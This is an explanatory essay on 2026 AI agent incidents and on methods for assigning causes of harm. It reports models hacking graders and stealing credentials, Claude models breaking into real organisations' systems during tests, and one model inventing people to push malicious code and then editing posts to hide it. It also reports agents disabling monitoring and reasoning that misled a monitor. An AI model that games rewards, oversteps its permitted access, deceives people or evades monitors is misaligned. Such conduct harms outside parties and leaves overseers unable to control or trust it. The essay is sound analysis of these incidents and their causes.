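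Anthropic later ran an experiment much closer to the Hugging Face incident. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model, which they called Hacker-Opus, on 80 of the company's real training environments that they knew to be hackable. In a simulation based on the incident, Hacker-Opus attacked the package service, stole credentials, used Hugging Face to look for the answers and tried to take over the grader. In another simulation, it found notes from an earlier agent that had considered attacking Hugging Face and stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus checked that the target appeared to be real and went ahead with the attack.

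Before the training on hackable tasks, the model never made an unauthorised attack in any of these simulations. This comparison is the closest anyone has come to a but-for test of OpenAI's first explanation, though it used another company's model and simulated networks. Qi and colleagues also collected bad environments on purpose, whereas an ordinary training run would mix them with many sound ones. They conclude only that reward hacking in training is a "plausible risk factor" for such incidents.

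Hacker-Opus behaved well when it could see no grader, and Qi and colleagues found no attempts by the model to preserve itself or sabotage research. The essay *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes the pattern as a habit that spreads from graded tasks to other graded tasks without changing the model's ordinary ethics. However, the same model that refused to help with a terrorist plot would help once the prompt stated that a grader was scoring the answer.

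### Siding with the grader

Højmark and colleagues measured this attention to the grader directly. A model's score can't reveal it, so they changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed too. Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt would not be enough, because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise that it was being tested.

The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies faced the same coding task, which they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. If information about what the grader rewards affects a model's behavior, the two copies should behave differently, and the size of the difference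 measures that effect.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader said to reward completion | Broke the promise: grader said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reward training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in reward training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In 14 coding evaluations that used harmless preferences, such as the style of quotation marks, the grader's influence also tended to grow during training. The balance of influence between other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment with gpt-oss-120b, an open model, beliefs about the grader shifted the model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and by 86 points after researchers had trained it to cheat on tests.

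The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it read any documents, so most of the gap comes from how sharply it turned honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded. This means developers can get honest behaviour by rewarding it, but only for as long as the model believes the reward is there.

These were intermediate versions of o3 with no safety training, and the trend varied between evaluations. It may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released versions from before and after its reward training, and did not find the effect. This was a small project on a training course, but it suggests that reward training doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking, and that the kind or amount of training matters.

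The ExploitGym agents got a false belief about their grader from a published paper. They acted on it in much the same way as the models in which Højmark and colleagues had to plant such beliefs.

### Why the habit might spread

In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues offered a mathematical account of why training makes some traits more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces it as "trait selection decomposition", a way to break the change in a trait's frequency into the separate training pressures that cause it. The researchers, from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested the framework on several training set-ups. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to a similar hypothesis.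 In that model, reward-seeking becomes dominant if training is varied enough, even if it starts out very rare.

Suppose a model trains on 2,000 tasks, and a strategy's weight in the model's behaviour doubles for every 100 tasks on which the strategy earns reward. At the start, a trick that works on one kind of task has a weight of 100,000, and working out what the grader wants has a weight of 1.

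If all 2,000 tasks are of the same kind, both strategies double in weight 20 times and the trick stays 100,000 times as heavy. If there are instead 20 kinds of task with 100 of each, and each kind needs its own trick, every trick doubles just once, to 200,000. The strategy of working out what the grader rewards works on all 2,000 tasks, so it doubles 20 times to about 1,050,000, more than five times the weight of any trick.

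Doing the task honestly is also a general strategy, so variety should favour it just as much if none of the tasks are broken. If all 2,000 can be done honestly, honest work also doubles 20 times and keeps pace with working out what the grader rewards. If a fifth of them can be passed only by cheating, honest work doubles only 16 times, and working out what the grader rewards gains sixteenfold relative to it. On this simple model, a developer that makes its training more varied without repairing the broken tasks makes the problem worse.

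The example assumes that a strategy learned on one kind of task carries over fully to the others, but real models may be less consistent. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model may do in one setting and not in another. The framework also does not show what happened inside OpenAI's internal model, which the company has restricted access to.

### An outlier or a pattern

In its technical report, OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" caused by "a rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Most of the remedies it lists are engineering changes: tighter isolation, more monitoring, better graders and clearer rules about who can stop a run. Critics think the problem is deep and that the company wrongly sees it as routine.

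Calling the break-in an "outlier" is hard to defend. The three ingredients tend to produce one another, because an agent with an impossible task keeps trying, and an agent that keeps trying looks for help. The same thing had already happened in May on tasks unrelated to hacking. In one, an agent couldn't open the linked documents it needed from a spreadsheet, so it tried to break out. In another, an agent that lacked a protein database left a note asking others for the file. Hacker-Opus behaved similarly in simulation, and Anthropic's released models have since broken into real systems during tests.

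Reward hacking is common beyond these cases. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2026 survey, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reports that modern agents often cheat, and that some cite the instruction not to cheat while doing so. A November study on Redwood Research's blog found that several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, appear to hack because it raises their score. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the study's three authors, had also worked on METR's investigation. In the discussion of a LessWrong post, *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems*, a researcher from Højmark's team describes a surprising number of conversations at AI companies in which people asked why reward-seeking was even bad.

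OpenAI did take the incident seriously. In its summary, it calls the incident a "warning shot" and accepts that current models could escape human control. In August it was still holding back its largest planned run of reward training. There are also signs that ordinary engineering can reduce reward hacking. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports on a benchmark from the security start-up Gray Swan, in which GPT-6.2 Astra hacked its reward 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, the lowest rate of any model tested. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were at 4.1%, and several other companies' models were above 10%.

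The critics and the company are partly answering different questions. Routine measures would very probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. A monitor or a better-informed decision on 5 July could have stopped it, whatever the models were inclined to do. The critics have the stronger case on whether such measures remove the inclination, because a reward-seeking model can also do well on a test for cheating. Højmark and colleagues saw models, including GPT-5.5, treat their set-up as a test and choose what they thought the testers wanted. Qi and colleagues found it very hard to tell from ordinary behavioural checks that anything was wrong with Hacker-Opus.

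OpenAI's plan to grade how a model completes a task, as well as whether it does, has the same ambiguity. It may teach models to respect limits, or it may teach them that this grader checks methods. The two lessons would lead to different behavior only in situations that a model treats as unobserved.

Isolation and monitoring are more dependable in the meantime because they don't require anyone to know a model's goals, but they have to stay switched on. On 4 November, Alec Harris wrote on Redwood Research's blog that OpenAI's agents kept disabling monitoring, and judged that the company was handling this only partly well. Harris was still concerned about weak points in the monitoring and about how little OpenAI had disclosed about which cases reach a human reviewer.

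## Anthropic's misconfigured tests and a changed diagnosis

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began checking whether its Claude models had ever got online during cybersecurity tests. It found that some had, through a connection that should not have existed, and that they had entered outside organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had to break out of their test environment to reach the internet. Anthropic first blamed mainly the way the tests were run. Six weeks later it concluded that the models had also behaved badly.

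### The tests and the intrusions

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but didn't say which systems were off limits. As in OpenAI's tests, the filters that block dangerous cybersecurity work were off. Irregular, a start-up that builds such tests for several AI companies, supplied the environments. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the live internet connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

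Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July and found three incidents. It found a fourth in August, then scanned about 481 million transcripts of its models' work without finding anything else as serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes all four:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable in January. It tried eight times to give up, but the command for ending the test didn't work. It then entered an outside party's machine and read one person's personal information.
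- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target, which had almost the same name. This happened in four runs. In the most aggressive one, the model downloaded users' email addresses, read chat histories and deleted an account.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, expecting the fictional company to install it. Fifteen outside systems ran the package before the registry removed it within an hour. All fifteen probably belonged to security firms that inspect new packages. One leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that firm's live database.
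- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down after 24 hours. It went looking elsewhere, broke into an unrelated organisation's system, and stopped when it recognised a real company.

By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations it then knew about. Neither had noticed the intrusion.

### From operational failure to misalignment

In July Anthropic judged the three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. The models had been told that there was no internet, and such exercises often include realistic details, so a lifelike target wasn't clear evidence of a real one. Attacking the target was also the assignment. On this account the models made an understandable mistake about where they were. The research model had stopped once it realised its target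 was real, which made the company somewhat optimistic about newer models.

That account already had weak points. Opus 4.7 had recognised that it was inside a real company's system and carried on. Early in its run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", before persuading itself that the internet was simulated. In August the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* described a model pursuing its goal after its own reasoning had flagged a problem.

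On 9 September Anthropic reported two forms of misalignment. *Biased reasoning* meant the models read evidence selectively, in ways that justified what they were doing. *Recklessness* meant they kept trying to solve the task even when this could do harm. The company also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

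Anthropic still thinks that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. The September diagnosis added a second cause to this operational one. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), an update Anthropic published on 31 August, had already named both.

### Replaying the Mythos 5 run

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. To find out whether it could have recognized that they were real, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the results Mythos 5 had received during the run, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said that the system was real at only about 1% of its actions.

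The comparison is a little unfair, because the fresh copies lacked the instructions saying there was no internet. Someone with good reason to expect a simulation should interpret an ambiguous clue differently from someone who has no such reason. But enough clues should overcome the expectation. Suppose the instructions justify odds of 1,000 to 1 that everything is simulated, and each independent clue doubles the odds that it is real. After ten clues the odds are about even, and after twenty they are about 1,000 to 1 that it is real.

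Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions. Its clues were not independent, because one very elaborate simulation could have produced many of them. The model never tested that possibility systematically.

*Resampling* gives stronger evidence. Researchers cut a transcript at a chosen point, change something in it, and let the model continue from there many times. This works like a but-for test on a single decision. If the model went ahead only because it thought the target was simulated, it should hold back more often when given better evidence that the target is real.

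Anthropic tried this at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package. With signs of a real system added, the model said the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. The added signs had almost no effect on what it did, and it took actions outside its permitted environment in about 45% of replays either way.

The researchers then added a line stating that the server was on the public internet. In those replays, the model never published the package there, though in 22% of them it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead.

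So the belief in a simulation did matter, but the model stopped only when it was nearly certain that the belief was false. Continuing despite doubt is reckless, even if the belief was sincere. Someone who fires a gun at a passer-by, thinking there is a one-in-twenty chance that it is loaded, can't be excused because they believed it was empty. In one replay, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When a researcher pointed out in a question that it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2%. Across similar exchanges, it retreated from its earlier admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back 7% of the time.

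The model's own progress also seems to have made it harder to stop. A reminder to leave other systems alone stopped it in 90% of replays when that was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three steps of its own work came in between. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". The model's answers to questions about harm changed in a similar way. Shortly after it committed to the plan, up to 88% acknowledged that it might affect real systems, but almost none did by the time it published the package.

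Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity with a tool that turns it into written descriptions. For 234 actions, the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated, but for 44 of those, the tool's description suggested that it was real. Anthropic treats this evidence as weak because the tool can produce false descriptions. It found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. It is unclear whether Mythos 5 had a hidden doubt or simply kept its first impression, but the charge of recklessness doesn't depend on which is true.

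The differences between conditions in the replays are more trustworthy than any single percentage. Each replay starts from a transcript that already contains a long attack, which may encourage the tested model to continue it. Another AI model generates the simulated responses that the tested model gets, and AI graders classified most of the results.

### How the three models differed

Anthropic replayed the three incidents it had disclosed in July, and the models had gone wrong in different ways.

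| Model | What it concluded about its target | A change that had little or no effect | A change that stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Simulated | Signs of a real system | A flat statement that the server was on the public internet |
| Research model | Part of a replica of the whole internet | The name of a real company | A statement, inserted in its own reasoning, that the target was real |
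| Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | A record showing an established business | A note from the operator forbidding access |

Opus 4.7 fits the July account worst, because when asked during the attack whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time. It also claimed 75% of the time that it had permission to be there, but when the researchers asked who had given that permission, it conceded every time that nobody had. It almost never asked whether it was allowed in, though it seems to have respected limits once it noticed them. A banner prohibiting access to the company's system cut the share of replays in which it accessed the system from about 69% to 23%, mostly to read pages.

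The research model did test at length whether the internet was real, but it reached the wrong conclusion. Whenever researchers later asked it about bias, its answers acknowledged at least some. Its decision to stop looks less reassuring than it did in July, because when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each additional ten actions carried the same independent chance, the model would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. If the chances were not independent, it might have continued for as long as the test allowed.

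The researchers got much better results by simply telling the research model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. When they replayed the moment its target disappeared, the model quit within four steps every time. A working exit might well have prevented that incident, and perhaps also the one involving Opus 4.6, which had tried to leave but couldn't.

### Whether newer models do better

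To test other models, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside its stated limits. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs. Its successors, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively.

That is a large improvement on Mythos 5, but not on every earlier model. Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in April or later, scored 22% on the same exercise. In July Anthropic had said that the incidents were consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately, though it wanted more testing. These results suggest that Mythos 5 was unusually bad rather than that models were steadily improving. The newest models did improve on older ones in a separate test, which measured how often they tried to leave an isolated environment.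 Mythos 5 tried in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

None of these figures estimates how often the models would do harm in ordinary use, because the AI model that ran the exercises was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The exercises were also simulations, so a model that called them simulations was right. In every run with severe harm, the model had written that at least part of the situation was fake. Sometimes Mythos 5 accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people were bots.

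A model that misbehaves only when it has good evidence that nobody can be hurt is much less worrying than one that reaches that conclusion whenever it needs an excuse. Researchers can't easily distinguish the two with a simulated test.

### What training may have contributed

Anthropic searched its training records for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Mild versions, such as arguing that a shortcut was technically within the rules, appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's early training episodes and 2.0% of its late ones. If training had consistently rewarded this reasoning, the rate should have risen, as the rate of out-of-bounds probing did in OpenAI's training.

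A rarer pattern looks more like the incident. In about 0.025% of episodes, Mythos 5 did something reckless or dishonest and excused it by saying the website or application was fake. These cases were concentrated in computer tasks where a flaw had removed the intended solution. The model was right that the websites were fake. Anthropic suggests that models trained largely in simulations may tend to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. This would resemble goal misgeneralisation, except that the model would be carrying a belief, not a goal, from training into the wrong setting.

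Anthropic is more confident that it was a mistake to drop a few training tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without, and chose the one without, which was also trained with a penalty for asking unnecessary questions. That version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the normal variation between training runs, and staff found it much more usable.

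The choice resembles OpenAI's release of the flattering GPT-4o update, since both companies gave more weight to people's liking for a model than to a faint warning. Anthropic's warning was fainter than OpenAI's, and Anthropic had some evidence that the omitted tasks made the model lazy, though it now doubts that they did.

Anthropic later tested the effect by taking a copy of Mythos 5 from halfway through training and finishing it with a wider range of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the copy averaged about 2.8 and the finished Mythos 5 about 4.1. The tasks seem to help, but the experiment used a broader set than the one the company had dropped, and it measured behaviour in simulations, so it can't show that keeping the original tasks would have prevented the attack.

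Anthropic hypothesizes that flawed training tasks also contributed to the incidents. During a month-long freeze in April, it flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems including reward hacking and broken tasks. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors.

### Isolation, the supplier and the model

Cutting off internet access would have prevented all four incidents, whatever was wrong with the models, and it was the easiest thing to get right. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy described it as a matter of "basic control measures" in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

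Semafor also reports that models from Meta and OpenAI had compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. OpenAI's model had likewise attacked a real website with the same name as a fictional target (OpenAI, 2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the trouble to the supply chain for evaluations rather than to four separate model failures.

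Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the name clash to "human oversight". The company argues that the incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model, because the real website was so poorly protected that most leading models could have broken into it. That is a good argument about the models' abilities, but it is weak evidence of how willing they are to attack. In Anthropic's replays, models given the same transcript behaved very differently.

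Irregular also says that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. That figure includes all the runs in which a model stayed inside the simulation, so it doesn't show how often a model attacked once it had lost its target and found a way online. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected to Irregular treating the cases as essentially one event: "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident."

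Anthropic shares responsibility for the operational failure with the supplier. Anthropic's instructions didn't set limits, nobody watched the runs as they happened, and the exit command that didn't work for Opus 4.6 was part of Anthropic's software. The company now asks its testing partners to confirm that every task can be solved and to phrase limits as orders. An order such as "You should not access the internet" is still clear when someone has left a connection open, which would make the statement "You do not have internet access" false.

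Better monitoring would have helped, but Mythos 5's reasoning could mislead a monitor. An Anthropic system that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. When the researchers hid the reasoning, it flagged about half. Reading the agents' reasoning would have helped OpenAI, but it made this monitor less effective. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

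The case for blaming the models as well is that isolation can't protect people when an agent needs the internet to do its job. The British government ran a test in the same month under conditions closer to these.

### The UK test with internet access allowed

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its test agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. Nobody had told the agents they were offline. Their instructions listed the simulated networks they were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but didn't cover what they were allowed to do online.

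AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models between 25 and 28 July. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that these occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs.

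In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the model in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless, whereas Anthropic had found no concealment in its own four incidents. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

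The July explanation can't account for this, because the same model behaved in much the same way without a false statement about the internet and without Irregular's involvement. The set-up still mattered, since in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to think it couldn't solve the task within the rules. But AISI notes that in other runs the agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed.

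AISI and Anthropic published further analyses on 23 October. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. AISI also found that other models made unauthorised attacks in simulations.

According to Infobae, adding a warning about harm to real people to the model's notes before the attack cut the 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers raised this to 5%. In September's replays, a plain statement that the server was real stopped Mythos 5 from publishing its package, but the researchers had inserted it just as the model was about to commit to the plan. Clear warnings therefore seem to work on this model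 mainly before it starts.

Anthropic has given METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation of the company's four incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic was separate from this investigation and concerned the speed of the company's AI research, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out. METR does not appear to have published its findings on the incidents by early December. For now, most of the evidence about them comes from Anthropic, which trained the models, though the company has released the Mythos 5 transcript for other researchers to examine.

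## How investigators separate the causes of a failure

Anthropic's two diagnoses of its cybersecurity incidents are compatible. Cutting off internet access would have prevented the attacks, and a model that stopped when it detected signs of a real target very probably would have too. Both factors therefore pass the but-for test. The test is good for finding things that somebody could have changed, but it doesn't measure how much of the harm each one caused.

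### Where the but-for test breaks down

In the earlier example, an invented company's customer-retention agent harasses people. The agent has a bad training target (A), and the company lacks a safeguard (B) because nobody reads the messages before they go out.

Suppose first that the harassment needed both faults: the target led the agent to write cruel messages, and there was no reader to stop them. The engineers could have prevented all the harassment by fixing the target, and the managers could have done so by hiring a reader. Each fault is therefore a full but-for cause, and each group can truthfully say that the other could have prevented it all.

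Now suppose that either fault is enough to cause the harassment, a situation philosophers call overdetermination. An agent trained on the bad target learns to press customers so subtly that a reader would approve its messages. An agent trained on a better target would still respond to the instruction "reduce churn" with openly cruel messages, which would reach customers because nobody reads them. Preventing the harassment now requires both fixing the target and hiring a reader. Because neither fault is a but-for cause, applying the test mechanically would clear both groups.

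Most real cases are a matter of degree, and in these the test's figures don't sum to the total harm. Suppose 100 customers a month complain when both faults are present, 40 when only the target is bad, 10 when only the reader is missing, and none when neither fault is present. Fixing the target alone would prevent 90 complaints, and hiring a reader alone would prevent 60. Each figure is correct for that repair, but they add up to 150 complaints when there were only 100.

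### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a way round this in 1953, for dividing the winnings of a team among its members. Applied to a harm, it works by adding the factors one at a time, noting how much harm each one adds when it arrives, and averaging over every possible order. Two factors have two orders. If v is the amount of harm with the listed factors present, A's share is

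½ [v(A) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(A and B) − v(B)].

| | Harm with A only | Harm with B only | Harm with both | But-for causes | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm needs both | 0 | 0 | 1 | Both | ½ | ½ |
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | Neither | ½ | ½ |
| Complaints | 40 | 10 | 100 | Both, in part | 65 | 35 |

When the harm needs both faults, the second one added accounts for all of it, and when either is enough, the first one does. Averaging over the two orders gives each fault half in both cases. The shares always add up to the total harm. *Who's responsible?* (Yona, Ghorbani and Zou, 2021) lists this as one of four conditions that only the Shapley value meets in full. The others are that a factor that never changes the outcome gets nothing, that interchangeable factors get equal shares, and that the shares for two separate harms can be added.

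An equal split between two faults doesn't show whether the harm needed both or whether either was enough. Engineers need to know this because if the harm needs both faults, the company can fix whichever is cheaper, but if either is enough, it must fix both. Engineers can record the distinction in a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to its causes and joins them with an "and" where the accident needed all of them and an "or" where any one was enough.

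The shares also depend on how the investigator groups the faults. Suppose the harassment required the bad target, the missing reader and the lack of any limit on messages per customer. If the investigator lists these as three faults, each gets a third. Grouping the last two as "missing safeguards" raises the target's share to a half, though nothing about the agent has changed.

The calculation also requires the outcome for every combination of factors, including combinations that never occurred. Ten factors, each either present or absent, have 1,024 combinations. An engineer can sometimes simulate them all on a computer, but nobody could simulate the childhood of the plaintiff who sued Meta and YouTube.

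Even a perfect Shapley calculation would not show who was at fault. The Tempe crash could not have happened without Elaine Herzberg on the road, so a calculation that listed her presence as a factor would attribute part of the crash to it, whether or not she had done anything wrong.

### Algorithm or data

Yona and colleagues apply the idea to a common dispute about machine learning. A program that sharpens pixelated photographs turned a photograph of Barack Obama into an image of a white man. Some people blamed the training photographs, which had too few non-white faces. Others replied that no dataset is perfectly balanced and that a different training objective would have done much better.

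To show how one might divide responsibility between an algorithm and its training data, Yona and colleagues trained a simple algorithm to recognise gender from photographs. Only 21% of the 1,000 training photographs showed women, and 5% showed Black people. On a balanced set of test photographs, the algorithm was right 94% of the time, but it was 22.9 percentage points more accurate for white men than for Black women. Using their extension of the Shapley value, the researchers attributed 22.1 of those points to the algorithm and 0.8 to the data.

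The finding against the algorithm comes largely from the choice of comparison. The researchers compared it with a hypothetical algorithm that is equally accurate for every group whatever data it gets, so the real algorithm's share is its average accuracy gap when it trains on random subsets of the same 1,000 photographs. Those subsets are, on average, as short of women and Black people as the full set, so the calculation hardly tests a balanced collection, which is what people who blame the data have in mind. The photographs had also passed through a network already trained on more than 200,000 pictures of celebrities, and any bias from those pictures counts against the algorithm.

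In a second, more convincing example, which is artificial, a fifth of the training examples have the wrong label. A flexible algorithm learns the wrong labels and gets 80% of the test right, while a simpler one can't fit them and gets everything right. The flexible algorithm's 20-point loss requires both its flexibility and the bad labels, and the method divides the loss between them.

### Tracing harm through the life of a model

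Knowing that "the data" caused a problem isn't enough to fix it. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes two hypothetical colleagues at a hospital. One trains a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women. The model had too few examples of women, so it improves when she adds more of their records. The other trains a model to rate job applicants and finds that it rates women lower. Adding more women doesn't help, because the labels are ratings that people gave to earlier applicants, and those ratings reflect the raters' prejudice.

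Suresh and Guttag distinguish seven sources of harm, in rough order from collecting data to using the finished system.

| Source | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The data accurately reflect an unjust world | A model learns from news text to associate "nurse" with women |
| Representation bias | Some groups are scarce in the training data | An image collection has 45% of its pictures from the United States and 1% from China |
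| Measurement bias | A recorded quantity is a poor stand-in, or a worse one for some groups | Arrests stand in for crime, though police patrol some areas more heavily |
| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups that need different ones | A general language tool misreads emojis and song lyrics in posts by gang-involved young people |
| Learning bias | The training method widens gaps in accuracy | Compressing a model makes it worse mainly on rare cases |
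| Evaluation bias | The test data or scores don't reflect the people affected | Face-analysis benchmarks contain few dark-skinned women |
| Deployment bias | People use the system for a problem it was not built for | Judges use a prediction of reoffending to decide the length of a sentence |

The categories overlap. The health-care algorithm suffered from measurement bias because cost was a worse stand-in for illness among Black patients, and that bias came from a history of unequal access to care. Suresh and Guttag would expect the problem to remain if the developer added more records of the same kind, and the test in which the developer changed only the label supports their view.

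The framework is most useful for models that classify or predict, and it has no obvious place for an agent that searches for its grader's code. It also begins with the data and ends with the people using the system, so an investigator who followed it stage by stage could miss causes such as a sales director's bonus or a business model that depends on advertising.

### Looking for missing constraints

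Safety engineers have a broader method. Nancy Leveson, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that accidents in complex systems often happen when every component works as its designers specified. An investigator looking for a broken part will then find nothing, or will blame the person nearest the accident. Leveson treats safety as a problem of control, so the investigator lists the constraints that should have kept the system safe, finds out who or what was supposed to enforce each one, and asks why it wasn't enforced. The investigator starts with the machine and works up through its operators and their managers to the regulator.

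One constraint in Tempe was that something must always be ready to brake for a person in the road. Volvo's automatic braking was switched off, so in an emergency that required hard braking, the car depended on an operator who wasn't watching the road. Neither Uber nor Arizona made sure that operators watched it. An investigator looking for one broken part could have stopped at the software, which discarded an object's history, and missed the other causes.

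Leveson also asks what each person in control believed about the system at the time. The people who resumed OpenAI's tests in July 2026 didn't know that agents had been talking to one another. An investigator learns more by asking why the team that had seen a message board in May hadn't told them than by calling their decision careless.

Investigators in other industries already look for causes beyond the technical fault. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, treats aviation as the standard because aviation investigators almost always study the maintenance schedules, training and communication failures behind a fault. A framework by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan takes a similar approach to AI agents. It distinguishes factors in the system, such as its training data; factors in its surroundings, such as the tools it could use; and errors in its handling of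 the task, such as misreading a request.

The weakness of the systems approach is that it has no natural stopping point. Anyone who knows how an accident happened can think of another rule that might have prevented it, and that doesn't show the rule would have worked. The approach is good for finding candidate causes, but investigators still need something like the but-for test to check them.

### Counting causes across many incidents

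Investigators can also look for patterns across hundreds of failures. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the public AI Incident Database to identify six mechanisms of harm. Three are intentional: people design a system to do harm, misuse an ordinary one, or attack one. The unintentional mechanisms are failures of the AI system, failures of human oversight, and *integration harm*.

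British visa checks are an example of failed oversight. Voice-recognition software flagged 97% of the recordings from an English test as possible cheating, a rate that should have raised doubts about the software. Human reviewers still ruled more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the government cancelled people's visas.

Integration harm occurs when a system works as intended but its use has bad side effects in a particular setting. Starbucks used software to match staff shifts to the expected number of customers. The software saved the company money, but workers' hours changed constantly and at short notice. In Chicago, a gunfire detection system sent police out about 70 times a day, and they became slower to respond to emergency calls.

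Hoffmann then classified a random sample of 200 incidents and found that 89 involved a failure of the AI system, the most common mechanism. An incident can involve several mechanisms, so these 89 may have had other causes too. Hoffmann also defines failure broadly, to include biased output as well as errors and malfunctions. The health-care algorithm could count as a failure under that definition, although it predicted its training target accurately. The 89 incidents may therefore include systems that did what they were trained to do.

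### Systems that simply do not work

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) complain that discussions of AI risk usually assume the systems work, and they would probably see the 89 failures as support. Michigan's MIDAS system falsely flagged over 20,000 cases as unemployment fraud. A facial recognition trial by New York's transit authority reportedly had a 100% error rate, and the authority continued with it anyway. Raji and colleagues argue that worrying about misspecified goals assumes that the industry can get its systems to carry out any clearly stated goal. People who discuss such worries may overlook the simpler question of whether the product should be on sale at all.

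They reviewed 283 cases and sorted the failures into four groups:

- Some tasks are impossible, such as detecting criminality from a face.
- Some systems have engineering faults, including missing safety features.
- Some fail after release, when conditions change or somebody attacks them.
- Some sellers overstate or invent what their product can do.

The objection fits the Tempe crash, where the software never recognised a person as a pedestrian, but it doesn't fit the AI agents of 2026 well. Raji and colleagues called the fear of losing control of a highly intelligent agent "extremely premature", but four years later OpenAI's agents were competent enough to break into another company's servers to pass a test.

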